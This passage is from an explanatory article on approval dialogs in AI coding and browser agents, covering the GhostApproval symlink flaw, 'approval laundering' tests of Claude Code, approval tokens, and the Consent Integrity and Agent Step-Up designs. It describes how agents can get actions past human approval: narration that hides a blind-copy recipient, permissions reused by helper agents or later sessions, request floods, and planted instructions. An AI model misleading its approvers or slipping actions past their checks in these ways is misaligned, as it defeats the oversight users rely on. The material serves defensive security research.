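PhantomLint probably wouldn't catch the mistake in the README, because the sentence about recipes doesn't resemble an instruction to an AI system, and the tool examines the text elements of an HTML page, which don't include comments. A review program could instead compare the Markdown source with the visible words and report everything that isn't displayed. It would need to ignore ordinary formatting marks and handle link addresses separately.

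Such a program would very often report harmless text. In Nakibly and Babo's sample of popular projects, 102,355 READMEs contained hidden text, but only 107 of them, or about one in 950, had hidden text aimed at AI systems. If a review page raised a security alarm for every omission, people would soon ignore the alarms. A plain note such as "3 lines of this file do not appear on the page", with a button to show them, would suit the README better, because the user needs to read the old summary even though it is harmless.

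## Approval dialogs in AI agents, 2025 and 2026

The outdated summary in the README did no harm until the build script read it, but an agent acts as soon as a person accepts its approval dialog. In a typical coding agent, the approval step works like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as a shell command, a file edit or a message to send.
2. The surrounding program compares the call with the user's settings, which may allow it or refuse it outright.
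3. If the settings don't cover the call, the program displays it and waits.
4. The person accepts or refuses. If they accept, the program passes the call to the shell, the file system or the mail service.

Many dialogs also offer a choice such as "always allow", which stores a permission in the settings. Similar calls then skip the third step, so the user has approved commands that the model hasn't written yet.

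### What production systems show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running. Sixteen let people limit in advance which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and fourteen let them write rules for its behaviour. None used the main automated alternative in the research literature, which checks each action against the user's request.

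The dialogs differ in how much they tell the person:

| What the dialog shows | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare request to allow the action | ChatGPT Actions; Manus by default |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code by default |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI when it needs wider permissions; Microsoft Agent Framework |
| A diff | Claude Code for file edits; Devin for pull requests |
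| A plan of the work | Devin |
| A summary that expands on request | GitHub Copilot's agent mode; Cursor's administrator settings |

The most common approval prompt in daily use is a raw command on a single line. Fuller displays mostly accompany file edits and whole plans. These findings describe what companies publish about their products. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second spot-checked the classifications.

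Showing the raw command is enough for a user who can understand it and has time to read it. But Wang and colleagues say that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Clicking "always allow" reduces the number, but each click lets the agent do a little more without asking, and few products help users revoke that permission. A sandbox also reduces prompts, by giving the agent a restricted environment in which it can work without asking. Anthropic says that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. It works well as long as the sandbox contains nothing valuable.

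RTBAS, an academic design, requests approval only for actions it classifies as risky. In controlled tests it stopped every targeted attack and reduced usefulness by 2 per cent, but none of the 21 systems had adopted it.

### Narration, command and effect

An approval dialog can describe the same action in three ways. Suppose `notes.txt` in the user's project is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file, in this case notes that the whole team shares. The user asks for a reminder, and the agent proposes to add a line.

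| Kind of display | What the dialog says | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | "I'll add that to your notes." | the model |
| Literal command | `echo "Call Sam" >> notes.txt` | the tool call |
| Resolved effect | Adds one line to `/srv/team/notes.txt`, outside this project | the program, after following the link |

The model writes the narration, so the narration can be wrong like any other model output. Researchers showed in 2025 that it can misdescribe the action a person is approving. The literal command is better evidence because it is what the shell will receive. For that reason, the Consent Integrity and Agent Step-Up designs of 2026 build their dialogs from the pending action.

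Even so, the command looks the same whether `notes.txt` is an ordinary file or a link. The consumer's action, C(b, σ), depends on both the command b and the state of the computer σ. An injective view of the command shows the person exactly what b is but does not show σ. In the changeable expense form, the date played the role of σ.

To show the resolved effect, the program has to look up the relevant part of σ before it asks for approval. This is easy for a link, because the program can follow it, display the full path and make sure that it writes to that same path after approval. It is much harder for a command that starts other programs, because the agent's software may have to predict what they will do.

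### The GhostApproval dispute

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports that approval dialogs in some of six popular coding assistants named one file while the assistant wrote to another. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The companies had responded as follows by the time of publication:

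| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | fixed on 27 May, in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | fixed in version 3.0 |
| Augment | acknowledged the report but had released no fix |
| Windsurf | acknowledged the report but had released no fix |
| Claude Code | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions show a warning |

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* advised people who use Augment or Windsurf to watch for updates.

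Anthropic rejected the report on 15 February, a day after Wiz submitted it. The company said the case fell outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of dangers the product has to withstand. Users must confirm they trust a folder before they start a session there, and in Wiz's scenario the user had also approved the edit.

The best argument for this position is that trusting a folder already allows a lot. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), once the user accepts the trust prompt, a project's settings can start helper programs with the user's own access. Someone who has trusted a hostile project is therefore already exposed, and a more accurate edit dialog might not help them. Focusing on the decision to trust the folder would make more sense.

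But the trust prompt gives people little help in deciding whether to trust a project. Since version 2.1, Claude Code has asked, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with yes as the default answer. Help Net Security notes that an earlier version of the prompt warned that the project could run code, and gave users the option to trust the folder without its helper programs. A user who presses Enter at the newer prompt may not realise how much they have allowed.

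Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information. A person who sees the wrong file name has not approved the change that the program makes. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the real file, but the dialog did not show it. Wiz says that most of the vendors treated the behaviour as a flaw and fixed it, although by its own table only three of the six had done so. One of the three was Google, which owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*.

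Wiz leaves open whether a coding tool should protect people from a deceptive project or expect them to recognise one. But a dialog can mislead even when the project isn't deceptive. In the shared notes example, nobody is hostile and the user is right to trust the folder, yet a dialog that names only `notes.txt` hides a change to the whole team's file. Anthropic's argument is a reasonable basis for deciding what counts as a security vulnerability, but it doesn't justify omitting the real path, since showing it takes one lookup and one extra line on the screen.

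Anthropic seems to have accepted the need for a warning before the dispute began. On 7 July it told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had shipped a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. However, Wiz's table lists a later version, 2.1.42, for Claude Code, and Wiz confirms the warning only for version 2.1.173 and later. The first version of the warning may have missed the case Wiz tested, or one of the version numbers may be wrong.

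In November 2026 a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, relayed a security researcher's claim that the approval dialog in Claude Code's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code still hid a symbolic link's destination in version 2.1.322. According to the researcher, Anthropic had strengthened only the command-line program, and it closed the report about the extension too without treating it as a vulnerability. If the claim is right, the same agent shows different information about the same edit depending on where the user runs it.

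Wiz recommends that assistants resolve links before displaying a prompt, warn the user when a write would land outside the project, and wait for approval before writing anything. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before offering the user a choice, so their buttons could only undo the edit.

### An approved commit that saved too much

Links are a simple case because the program can look up the destination. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) examines harder cases, in which a command does more than its text shows or a permission applies more widely than the person may have expected. The paper is a single-author working draft that tests only Claude Code, in environments Wang constructed, so its percentages don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary projects.

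Wang uses G for a permission that a person has granted and c for a later tool call. E(c, σ) stands for everything the call causes on a computer in state σ, and Perm_G(c) for the effects that the permission's text allows. Approval laundering is Wang's term for what happens when the program runs c without asking again, even though either

- G doesn't cover c, or
- G covers c, but E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c), which means that the call has at least one effect beyond those allowed.

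Wang wrote a permission into Claude Code's settings, gave the model a harmless task and placed a marker where only an action beyond the permission would reach it. A small program recorded every tool call just before it ran. The tests involved no attacker and no planted instructions. Claude Code ran unattended, so no person read or clicked on a dialog. The study therefore tests what a permission allows once it is in place, not how carefully people read dialogs.

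One of the tests used Git, a program that stores versions of a project's files. A programmer first selects, or "stages", the changes to save and then saves them with a commit. A project can also have a commit hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit. The test went like this:

1. The permission covered exactly one command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the staged changes with the label "wip".
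2. The project had a hook that staged every changed file, as some real projects do.
3. A file of scratch notes contained an edit that nobody had staged.
4. The model worked on its task and ran the permitted command.
5. The hook staged the scratch notes, and the commit included them.

This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 66 per cent). In ten other runs, the model tried a narrower commit that named only the program file it had changed, and Claude Code blocked it because the command's wording didn't match the permission. In the remaining run, the model didn't try to commit.

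So the notes went into the commit every time the permitted command ran. The 45 per cent mostly reflects how often the model used the approved wording instead of a more careful version. Claude Code's exact matching worked against the user because it blocked the commits that named a single file and allowed the one that saved everything.

A dialog could have shown every character of `git commit -m "wip"`. It would have looked the same in a project without the hook, where the scratch notes would have stayed out of the commit. An exact display of a command shows what the shell will receive, but it doesn't show what the command will do.

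### What the other tests found

Wang sorted the failures into six classes and ran 19 or 20 valid tests of each, with two versions of the class that concerns tools. The last column of this table shows the result after Wang applied a defence called the approval token.

| Class | What went beyond the permission, as Wang defines it | Without token | With token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | a permitted test command started a script that read a file the permission didn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
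| Argument | the commit hook added the scratch notes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Temporal | a stored permission applied in a new session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Delegation | a helper agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool (a different tool) | the model tried to reach the network with a tool that had no permission | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool (the same name) | the command `cat` started a different program that was also called `cat` | 20 of 20 | not tested |
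| Semantic | the model's description of a command didn't name the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The two tool tests show the limits of Claude Code's own check. In every run, it refused a tool that the user hadn't permitted. But it compares only the tool's name and the text of the command, and the shell later determines which program `cat` runs. Even someone who checks every letter of `cat notes.txt` is assuming that `cat` runs the usual program.

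Only the semantic test concerns narration, the short description that the model writes for each command and that Claude Code's approval screen can display. In 18 of 20 runs, the description mentioned the file that the command touched. This is mildly reassuring, but Wang only checked for the file's name, and a description can name the right file and still be wrong about what will happen to it. The study also had no readers as participants.

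Some of the high figures depend on how Wang interprets a permission. The temporal test counts it as a failure if a stored rule works in a later session, but many people who click "always allow" probably expect exactly that. Wang says that the rule against reuse is a stipulation of the study, as is the rule that a helper agent needs its own permission. In the scope test, permission to run a project's tests could also be taken to include the files those tests read. The commit example is more convincing, because few people would expect a command with no file names to pick up an edit they had left unstaged.

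The runs weren't fully independent either. In all 138, Claude Code loaded extra plugin instructions and a summary of an earlier session, which may have influenced what the model did. After checking some results by hand, Wang corrected a scoring error, which raised the scope figure from 16 to 20. The correction was sound, because the original score had missed runs in which the program read the file and then refused an unrelated call. But Wang did the hand checks alone and could see the automatic verdicts while doing them.

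Wang tried to repeat the study with OpenAI's Codex CLI but found no approval prompts for individual tool calls in the mode that scripts can control, so there was nothing to test. The study's results may therefore reflect Claude Code's way of matching permissions as much as approvals in general.

### How the approval token works

The approval token is a form of binding, similar to the bank code tied to an amount and a payee. It covers seven facts about a permission:

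token = H_k(person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope, expiry)

H is a standard cryptographic function, and k is a secret key. The scope is the text of the permission, which may be an exact command or a pattern. The token works as follows:

1. When a person grants a permission, a separate process computes the token and stores it without giving it to the agent.
2. Before each tool call, a checking program looks for a permission whose text covers the call. If it finds none, it refuses.
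3. The checking program recomputes the token for the current person, agent, session and tool, and refuses the call unless it finds a stored token that matches and hasn't expired.

Wang evaluated the token mainly by replaying the recorded calls from 118 runs through the checking program. The program stopped every temporal and delegation failure, because a new session or a helper agent changes one of the seven facts. Six more runs with the check active in Claude Code gave the same result.

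The temporal result needs some caution. Claude Code doesn't record which session a stored permission came from, so Wang gave the token an invented session number. The test shows that the checking program detects a mismatch, but the test doesn't follow a real permission from one session to the next.

None of the six live runs completed its task after the refusal. In the delegation runs, Wang's prompt had told the main agent not to run the command itself, so it had no permitted way to finish. Wang didn't test whether the token can allow a legitimate handover to a helper while blocking an unwanted one. This matters because people who get too many refusals tend to loosen the settings.

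The token made no difference to the scope failures. The permission in that test was a pattern, `npm run test *`, which allows a project's test command with any ending. When a person grants a pattern, there is no complete command to record, so the token records the pattern. The model later ran the test command as permitted, with the right tool, agent and session. None of the seven facts had changed, so the token matched and the checking program allowed the command. The test script then read the extra file.

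The commit hook got past the token for the same reason. The token's check could not detect the hook. The check stopped only one argument failure, a run in which the model had added `&& git status`, a harmless status request, to the approved command. Claude Code accepts such additions, but the check required an exact match.

The prototype also kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read. Wang didn't test whether an agent would find and misuse the key, and says a finished product would have to store it somewhere the agent can't reach.

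### Checking effects as well as commands

An agent could also compare the computer's state at approval with its state just before execution, and ask for approval again if something has changed. This would catch a hook installed in between. It wouldn't have helped in Wang's tests, because the hook and the test script were already there when the permission took effect.

Wang suggests inspecting the project's hooks and scripts before granting a permission. A dialog for the commit could then say that the project has a hook that stages all changed files. This is feasible for a hook with one familiar command, but a long build script may start dozens of other programs, and software can't always predict what they will do. Wang did not test the method.

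A sandbox limits effects without predicting them. It could have stopped the test script from reading the extra file if that file lay outside the permitted folder. It wouldn't have kept the scratch notes out of the commit, because they were part of the project, which the agent needed to access.

For actions that are easy to reverse, a program can show the result instead of predicting it. A Git commit normally stays on the user's computer until someone sends it to a shared server. The agent's software could list the files that the commit actually contains and ask for approval before sending it. The person would then see the scratch notes while they were still easy to remove. The result of sending an email or a bank payment can't be checked this way before it takes effect, so the dialog has to describe the effect correctly in advance.

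## Approvals drawn from the action itself, 2026

If a model writes the description in an approval dialog, the email a person approves may differ from the one the agent sends. Several designs from 2026 therefore use separate software to draw the approval view from the pending action (trusted rendering) and make the approval valid only for that action (binding). These designs cover any action an agent can take, extending "what you see is what you sign" and the dynamic linking used for bank payments.

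### From the tool call to the approved action

The separate software, often called a gateway or mediator, has to run where the agent can't change it. When the agent proposes a tool call, the gateway works like this:

1. It intercepts the call before the call reaches the mail service, shell or bank.
2. It puts the call in canonical form, with one order for the fields and one way of writing each value.
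3. It computes a digest of that form and stores both.
4. It draws the approval card from the stored form. It leaves out the agent's narration or puts it in a separate box marked as untrusted.
5. It collects the person's approval for that digest.
6. It executes the stored call, once. If the agent submits a changed version after the approval, the digests differ and the gateway refuses.

Let q be the call, K(q) its canonical form and H the digest function. The person sees the view V(K(q)) and approves the digest h = H(K(q)), and the mail service receives K(q). The same rule applied to the rewritten payment order, where the page and the payment program both had to use the rewritten version.

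Trusted rendering prevents a person from approving a false description of the call, and binding prevents a different call from running after they approve a correct description. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) reports that a complete canonical display, combined with an exact comparison at the time of use, blocked the mismatches he tested in released agent products.

The digest covers the call but not the state of the computer. The gateway can follow a symbolic link in step 2 and put the real path in the canonical form, but a commit hook can still change what the call does.

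### The blind copy that the narration left out

In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. The agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to a second address.

| | The agent's narration | The card drawn from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | boss@example.test | boss@example.test and collector@example.test |
| Subject | Weekly report | Weekly report |
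| Risk note | none | two recipients |
| Who produces the text | the model | the gateway |

The narration is true but omits the second recipient. The agent could have written the same sentence about an email with no blind copy, so this is a display gap. When Kodathala and colleagues showed both views to 15 language models acting as approvers, all 15 approved the narration and refused the card.

In that example, the agent is working against the user. But a model could also carry over a blind-copied recipient from an earlier email by mistake, and the card would show it just as well.

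A card drawn from the real call can still omit too much. If it showed only the "to" field, it would be accurate but would hide the blind copy. One design in the study showed only the payee and the amount, as banks do. With a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks differences, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded against this card and 6 per cent against the full one.

### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

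Weng proposed Consent Integrity in June 2026 as the property that an agent's approval dialog should have. It has four conditions:

- Truthful rendering: a trusted program draws the view from the action itself, never from the agent's narration.
- Faithfulness: the view includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, which passwords the command reads, and whether it writes outside the project. This applies even if the command encodes those facts.
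- Trusted path: the agent can't draw over the approval screen or answer it.
- Bind-to-execution: no other action can run under the approval.

Faithfulness is the hardest condition to meet. An email has named fields that a program can copy onto a card, but a shell command can start any program on the computer. The command `./tidy notes.txt` doesn't show what `tidy` will do to the file. The mediator can read `tidy` if it is a short script, but if it is a compiled program, the mediator has only machine code, and no analyser can work out what every possible program will do.

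Weng's analyser partly solves this. It strips out padding, decodes text hidden in layers of encoding, and reads any local script the command would run. It also records where files came from, so it can warn that a command would run something the agent downloaded earlier.

When the analyser can't determine what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and prompts the person for approval. Weng uses the term "silent approval bypass" for a risky action that runs without the mediator either showing the risk or reporting that it couldn't inspect the action. Aiming for no silent bypasses is more realistic than aiming to explain every action, because the analyser can mark commands it doesn't understand. But the label gives the person little help, since they still have to judge a command that the analyser couldn't explain.

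The prototype is about 500 lines of Python and implements the analysis, the card and the binding. It doesn't intercept actions at the operating system level or provide a protected approval screen, and Weng didn't connect it to a commercial agent. The tests therefore measure how well the analyser classifies commands, on the assumption that every command reaches it.

### Results on two sets of commands

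Weng first tried the analyser on 22 deceptive cases written for the study. It explained 17 and marked the other five uninspectable. But the same person had written the analyser and the cases, and an earlier version of the prototype had also achieved a perfect score on its own cases while missing common abuses of trusted tools. Weng therefore gives more weight to two public collections of commands:

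| | GTFOBins | tldr-pages |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs | examples of normal use |
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

On GTFOBins, the analyser named a specific danger in 405 commands, marked 792 as uninspectable and silently passed the other 133. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which the analyser doesn't count as outside the project, and 19 wrote files in the project that would matter only if a later step used them. Eight did harmless things such as creating a folder. Weng regards the last 21, mostly unusual features of otherwise harmless tools, as real gaps in the analysis. Whether the other silent passes matter depends on what happens to the files later.

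The 10.0 per cent may also slightly overstate how well the analyser works. The figure was 15.0 per cent before Weng added checks for risky file destinations, broadened the check for reading passwords, and made the analyser inspect commands passed to another shell. The collection was independent of the original design, but Weng made these changes after seeing where the analyser fell short on it, so it is a less independent test of the improved version.

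On tldr-pages, 95.9 per cent of commands led to a prompt. Some of these prompts are warranted, such as those for commands that delete files. The 87.0 per cent marked uninspectable is a better measure of needless interruption, but it probably overstates the burden on a typical developer. The collection includes examples from 6,503 tools, far more than most developers use, and an example from an obscure program counts as much as one from a program people use every day.

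### How the trust list connects the two figures

The analyser has a list of trusted tools and lets some of their commands through without a prompt. All 133 silent passes used a tool on that list. On tldr-pages, 83.4 per cent of all commands were uninspectable because their tool wasn't on the list.

Let T be the trust list, s(T) the share of abusive commands that pass silently, and u(T) the share of ordinary commands marked uninspectable. If T′ contains everything in T and some further tools, then with the same analyser

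s(T) ≤ s(T′) and u(T) ≥ u(T′).

Adding the copying program `cp` to the list, for example, would let `cp notes.txt backup.txt` run without a prompt. But `cp` can also overwrite a file that another program depends on, and that command would run without a prompt too unless the analyser checked the destination. With an empty list, no command would run silently, but users would be prompted for nearly every one and would soon stop reading the prompts.

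Better analysis bases the decision on more than the tool's name, which is how Weng's added checks reduced silent passes. But Weng doubts that a mediator that is given only the command can avoid the trade-off, and suggests that future versions observe what programs do as they run. Actions are easier to analyze when an agent has only a few well-defined tools. For example, a call to a mail tool that accepts only recipients, a subject, a body and attachments needs much less decoding than a shell command.

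### A version for web browsers

Browser agents have an advantage because web forms contain named fields. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a working version for a browser in September. They criticised Weng for assuming the protected screen instead of building it, for not testing live agents, and for prompting too often.

The browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form it is about to submit. It doesn't rely on the button's label, because the website controls the label and could write "Save draft" on a button that sends a payment. The browser shows the details on an approval card in its own window, where the page can't alter them. It checks the form again when submitting it and stops if the recipient or amount has changed.

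In 293 trials, attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time with no approval step, 72 per cent with a dialog based on the button's label, and never with the card. The agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 per cent with no approval step. The card still interrupted the user 0.94 times per legitimate task, almost as often as the ordinary dialog. Only actions such as sending or paying required confirmation, so this rate isn't directly comparable with Weng's figures for shell commands.

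The approvers were simple programs, not people. With the ordinary dialog, they refused only when the label named an alarming action that the user hadn't requested. With the card, they refused everything the browser had marked as high risk. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the card's accuracy, but the approvers also followed a stricter rule when they saw the card. They approved no attacks with the card because the browser had flagged every attack in the test set, but a busy person might have approved some of them.

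### Agent Step-Up and its six card rules

Agent Step-Up, which Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, moves the approval to the user's phone. A gateway on a separate computer sends the card there, and the user approves it with a passkey. The passkey signs a value computed from the action's digest, the approval's identifier and a number used only once. The gateway keeps the signature as a receipt, which anyone with the user's public key can check later.

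Kodathala and colleagues don't claim that the basic design is new. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol from April, already let a user authorise one specific use of a secret, which a separate custodian then carries out so that the agent never holds the secret. Agent Step-Up adds detailed rules for the card:

1. Each value appears in quotation marks with its type, so that the word "true" and the logical value true look different. Different digests should always produce different cards.
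2. The card shows unusual or invisible characters as codes and replaces a long run of blanks with a count. It shortens long values, with a warning and a button to expand them.
3. Argument names chosen by the agent appear in their own section with a fixed prefix. The agent can't name an argument "Verified by" and make it look like part of the card.
4. The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, and the gateway checks each recipient to see whether it is new.
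5. The card carries a warning if the command passes program code directly to an interpreter such as Bash or Python.
6. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box labelled as untrusted.

The first rule requires an injective view of the action, meaning that two different actions never look the same, and the fourth exposes the blind copy. The gateway also rejects any argument that isn't in the tool's definition, so an agent can't add a field that the card has no rule for.

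A user can tick "allow similar" to avoid repeated prompts. This permission can let a payment amount vary up to a limit and a message's text vary up to a certain length, but it never lets the recipient, account, path or web address change.

### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that checks whether a security protocol keeps its promises against an attacker who controls the messages. In the model, the agent chooses every call and every word of narration. Tamarin proved that an approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that only an action the person approved can run, under three hypotheses:

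- H1: The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- H2: Only the person who holds the device can register the first passkey for their account.
- H3: The page that requests the signature shows the card belonging to that request.

When the researchers dropped any one of these, Tamarin found a way for the protection to fail. Without H1, for instance, the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, the card shows 500 to someone else, and the person approves based on the description. The signature is valid for the payment of 500, so the gateway makes it. H3 is necessary because a passkey doesn't display what it signs. The gateway serves the page, so the agent can't change it, but a compromised gateway could show one card and request a signature for another.

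H2 and H3 are engineering matters, but H1 concerns how people behave, so no proof can establish it. The model also assumes that different actions produce different cards. The software's automated tests check this assumption but can't rule out a mistake.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

Most developers use the approval feature of a runtime, the software that runs a model and its tools, instead of building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They tested nine by running small programs with a stand-in for the model, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, had no built-in approval feature. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

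In eight runtimes, the tests could measure whether an approval stayed tied to the original arguments. The table lists AutoGen with its gate for approving code, and CrewAI with its hook, which is developer code that runs before each tool call.

Three of the eight kept the approved arguments fixed, one did so only in part, and four did not:

| Runtime | Did the approved arguments stay fixed? |
|---|---|
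| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes; it rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| AutoGen (code approval) | yes; it ran exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | yes; the arguments stayed on the server |
| Google ADK | partly; a program that could write to the session store could change them |
| LangGraph | no; it used whatever arguments the saved state held when the run resumed |
| Agno | no, for the same reason |
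| Pydantic AI | no; it took the arguments from a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI (hook) | no; a later hook could change what an earlier one had approved |

Executing a stored copy of the approved call would close the gap in the last four. But the display can still be inaccurate even when the arguments are fixed. MCP lets a server ask the user a question through a form, and the software development kit passes on the server's wording unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through after the user accepted. Under MCP's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different method for sensitive requests.

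The researchers could check seven of the ten runtimes for a limit on the number of approval requests in a run, and none had one. By their reading, none of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. These findings describe the features as documented, and a careful developer can add some of the missing protection.

### Tests with simulated approvers

To measure the value of the card, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, some with planted instructions. They formed 609 pairs of a user's task and an unwanted action. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the unwanted action. The table shows how often that action went through:

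| Simulated approver | Agent's narration | Trusted card with the explanation | Trusted card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the display with the user's task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's words whenever they appear | 54% | 54% | 5% |

For the first approver, success fell from 0.54 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.65) to 0.03 (0.00 to 0.11). The remaining successes were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. The 0.03 is a best case, because this approver compares the card with the gateway's own rendering of the correct action, which makes it better at the task than any person.

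The second approver got no benefit from the card while the explanation was on it, which is what happens when H1 fails. The simulation doesn't show whether keeping the explanation in a closed box would help, because this approver reads any explanation the card includes. Until someone tests that with people, leaving the explanation off the card is the safer default.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

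Some agents now send approval requests to another model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, and collected 6,120 decisions. Every model did better with the card, and overall they refused 98 per cent of the attacks when they saw it, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the narration.

The 30 per cent figure is a poor measure of how careful the models were, because in three of the eight kinds of attack, including the added recipient, the narration contained nothing suspicious. No model refused in those three. One attack had the same narration as a harmless request. The models did well when the narration repeated the evidence, such as a misspelt web address.

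The card also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of the harmless requests, while they refused none when judging from the narration. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, in which the card showed text such as "<report placeholder>" in place of a real message. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models' stated reason was that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2 per cent. The placeholder can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 per cent if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

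Unlike the trusting simulated approver, the models weren't misled by the explanation. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. This is encouraging for automated review but doesn't show how people would respond.

### Where Agent Step-Up did not help

The second device made no measurable difference. The researchers compared the phone with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, and the results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison. The other three differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar". No test compromised the computer's display, so the results don't show whether the phone would help in that case. Using the phone still makes sense if the computer may be compromised or if someone will later need the signed receipt.

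In a test where the agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient, the "allow similar" option reduced the agent's success rate from 20 per cent to zero when the approver occasionally missed a detail. When the approver often approved without reading, the option raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

Floods of requests remained a serious problem. With no limits, an agent that kept asking always got an unwanted action approved. Agent Step-Up allows one waiting card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but floods still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time. Simple arithmetic shows why limits have only a modest effect. If a person misses a bad request with probability p, the chance of at least one mistake in n independent requests is

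1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2 and n = 3, the chance of at least one mistake is already 49 per cent. Making fewer requests reduces this risk, and so does a card that makes a mistake on each request less likely.

### Early adoption

Other projects had begun binding approvals to actions before Agent Step-Up appeared. In June 2026, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adopted a design that ties each approval to a digest of the whole action. When Kodathala and colleagues tested it, it refused every changed call, but it left it to developers to set any limits on the number of requests.

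TYPO3's *ADR-132* (August 2026), a decision record in the documentation of an open-source website system, describes a project that applied the idea unevenly. One approval screen checked a digest of what the person had reviewed, but a second screen for the same agent didn't supply one. The software could also execute an approved action after failing to record who had approved it. The new design addresses both faults.

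*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's IETF draft also from August, proposes a common format in which the approver signs one exact action with a key they hold. It has not been adopted as an internet standard. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments by Weng or by Kodathala and colleagues yet.

### A test with people

Neither Weng nor Kodathala and colleagues tested human approvers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, did so with a related set of displays. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each display had 20 participants:

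| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact arguments seems to have helped, but far less than the simulations suggest. Part of the reason is that two thirds of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. A card could show the correct file name and recipient without revealing what was in the file.

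The fourth display deals with this by tracking where each file's contents came from. If the agent makes a new file z from files x and y, the system keeps the history of both:

L(z) ⊇ L(x) ∪ L(y).

The card can then show that the attachment came from the full invoice rows. It did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this advantage was uncertain (95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). When the violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display, which suggests that one sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain a long history.

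## Showing reviewers the exact text

A well-organised approval card can still mislead if the names on it aren't exact. Someone who reads `report.csv` on a card can't tell whether the o is Latin or Cyrillic. The same problem affects emails, programs and settings files that people review outside approval dialogs. To check such details, reviewers need a raw view, which shows the text itself instead of the formatted result.

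### Five requirements for a raw view

A raw view works for prose, code and data if it meets five requirements:

1. Every character leaves a visible trace, including spaces at the end of a line and characters that have no shape.
2. Different bytes look different.
3. The text can't imitate the interface's own marks.
4. The interface counts and announces whatever it leaves out.
5. The consumer receives the bytes that the reviewer saw.

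An interface can make different bytes look different without showing where the difference is. If it printed a digest above an ordinary rendering, two commands that differed by one hidden character would produce different screens, but reviewers couldn't locate the character from either screen. A banner announcing hidden characters shows that they are present, but it looks the same whichever ones the file contains.

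Reviewers rely on the interface's messages, so model output that imitates them can mislead. If a model's answer ends with the line "Nothing omitted", the reader must be able to tell that the model wrote it. The interface can put its own messages in a heading or margin where model output can't appear. For a long answer, the heading might read "Lines 301 to 412 not shown (112 lines)".

### An algorithm for any text

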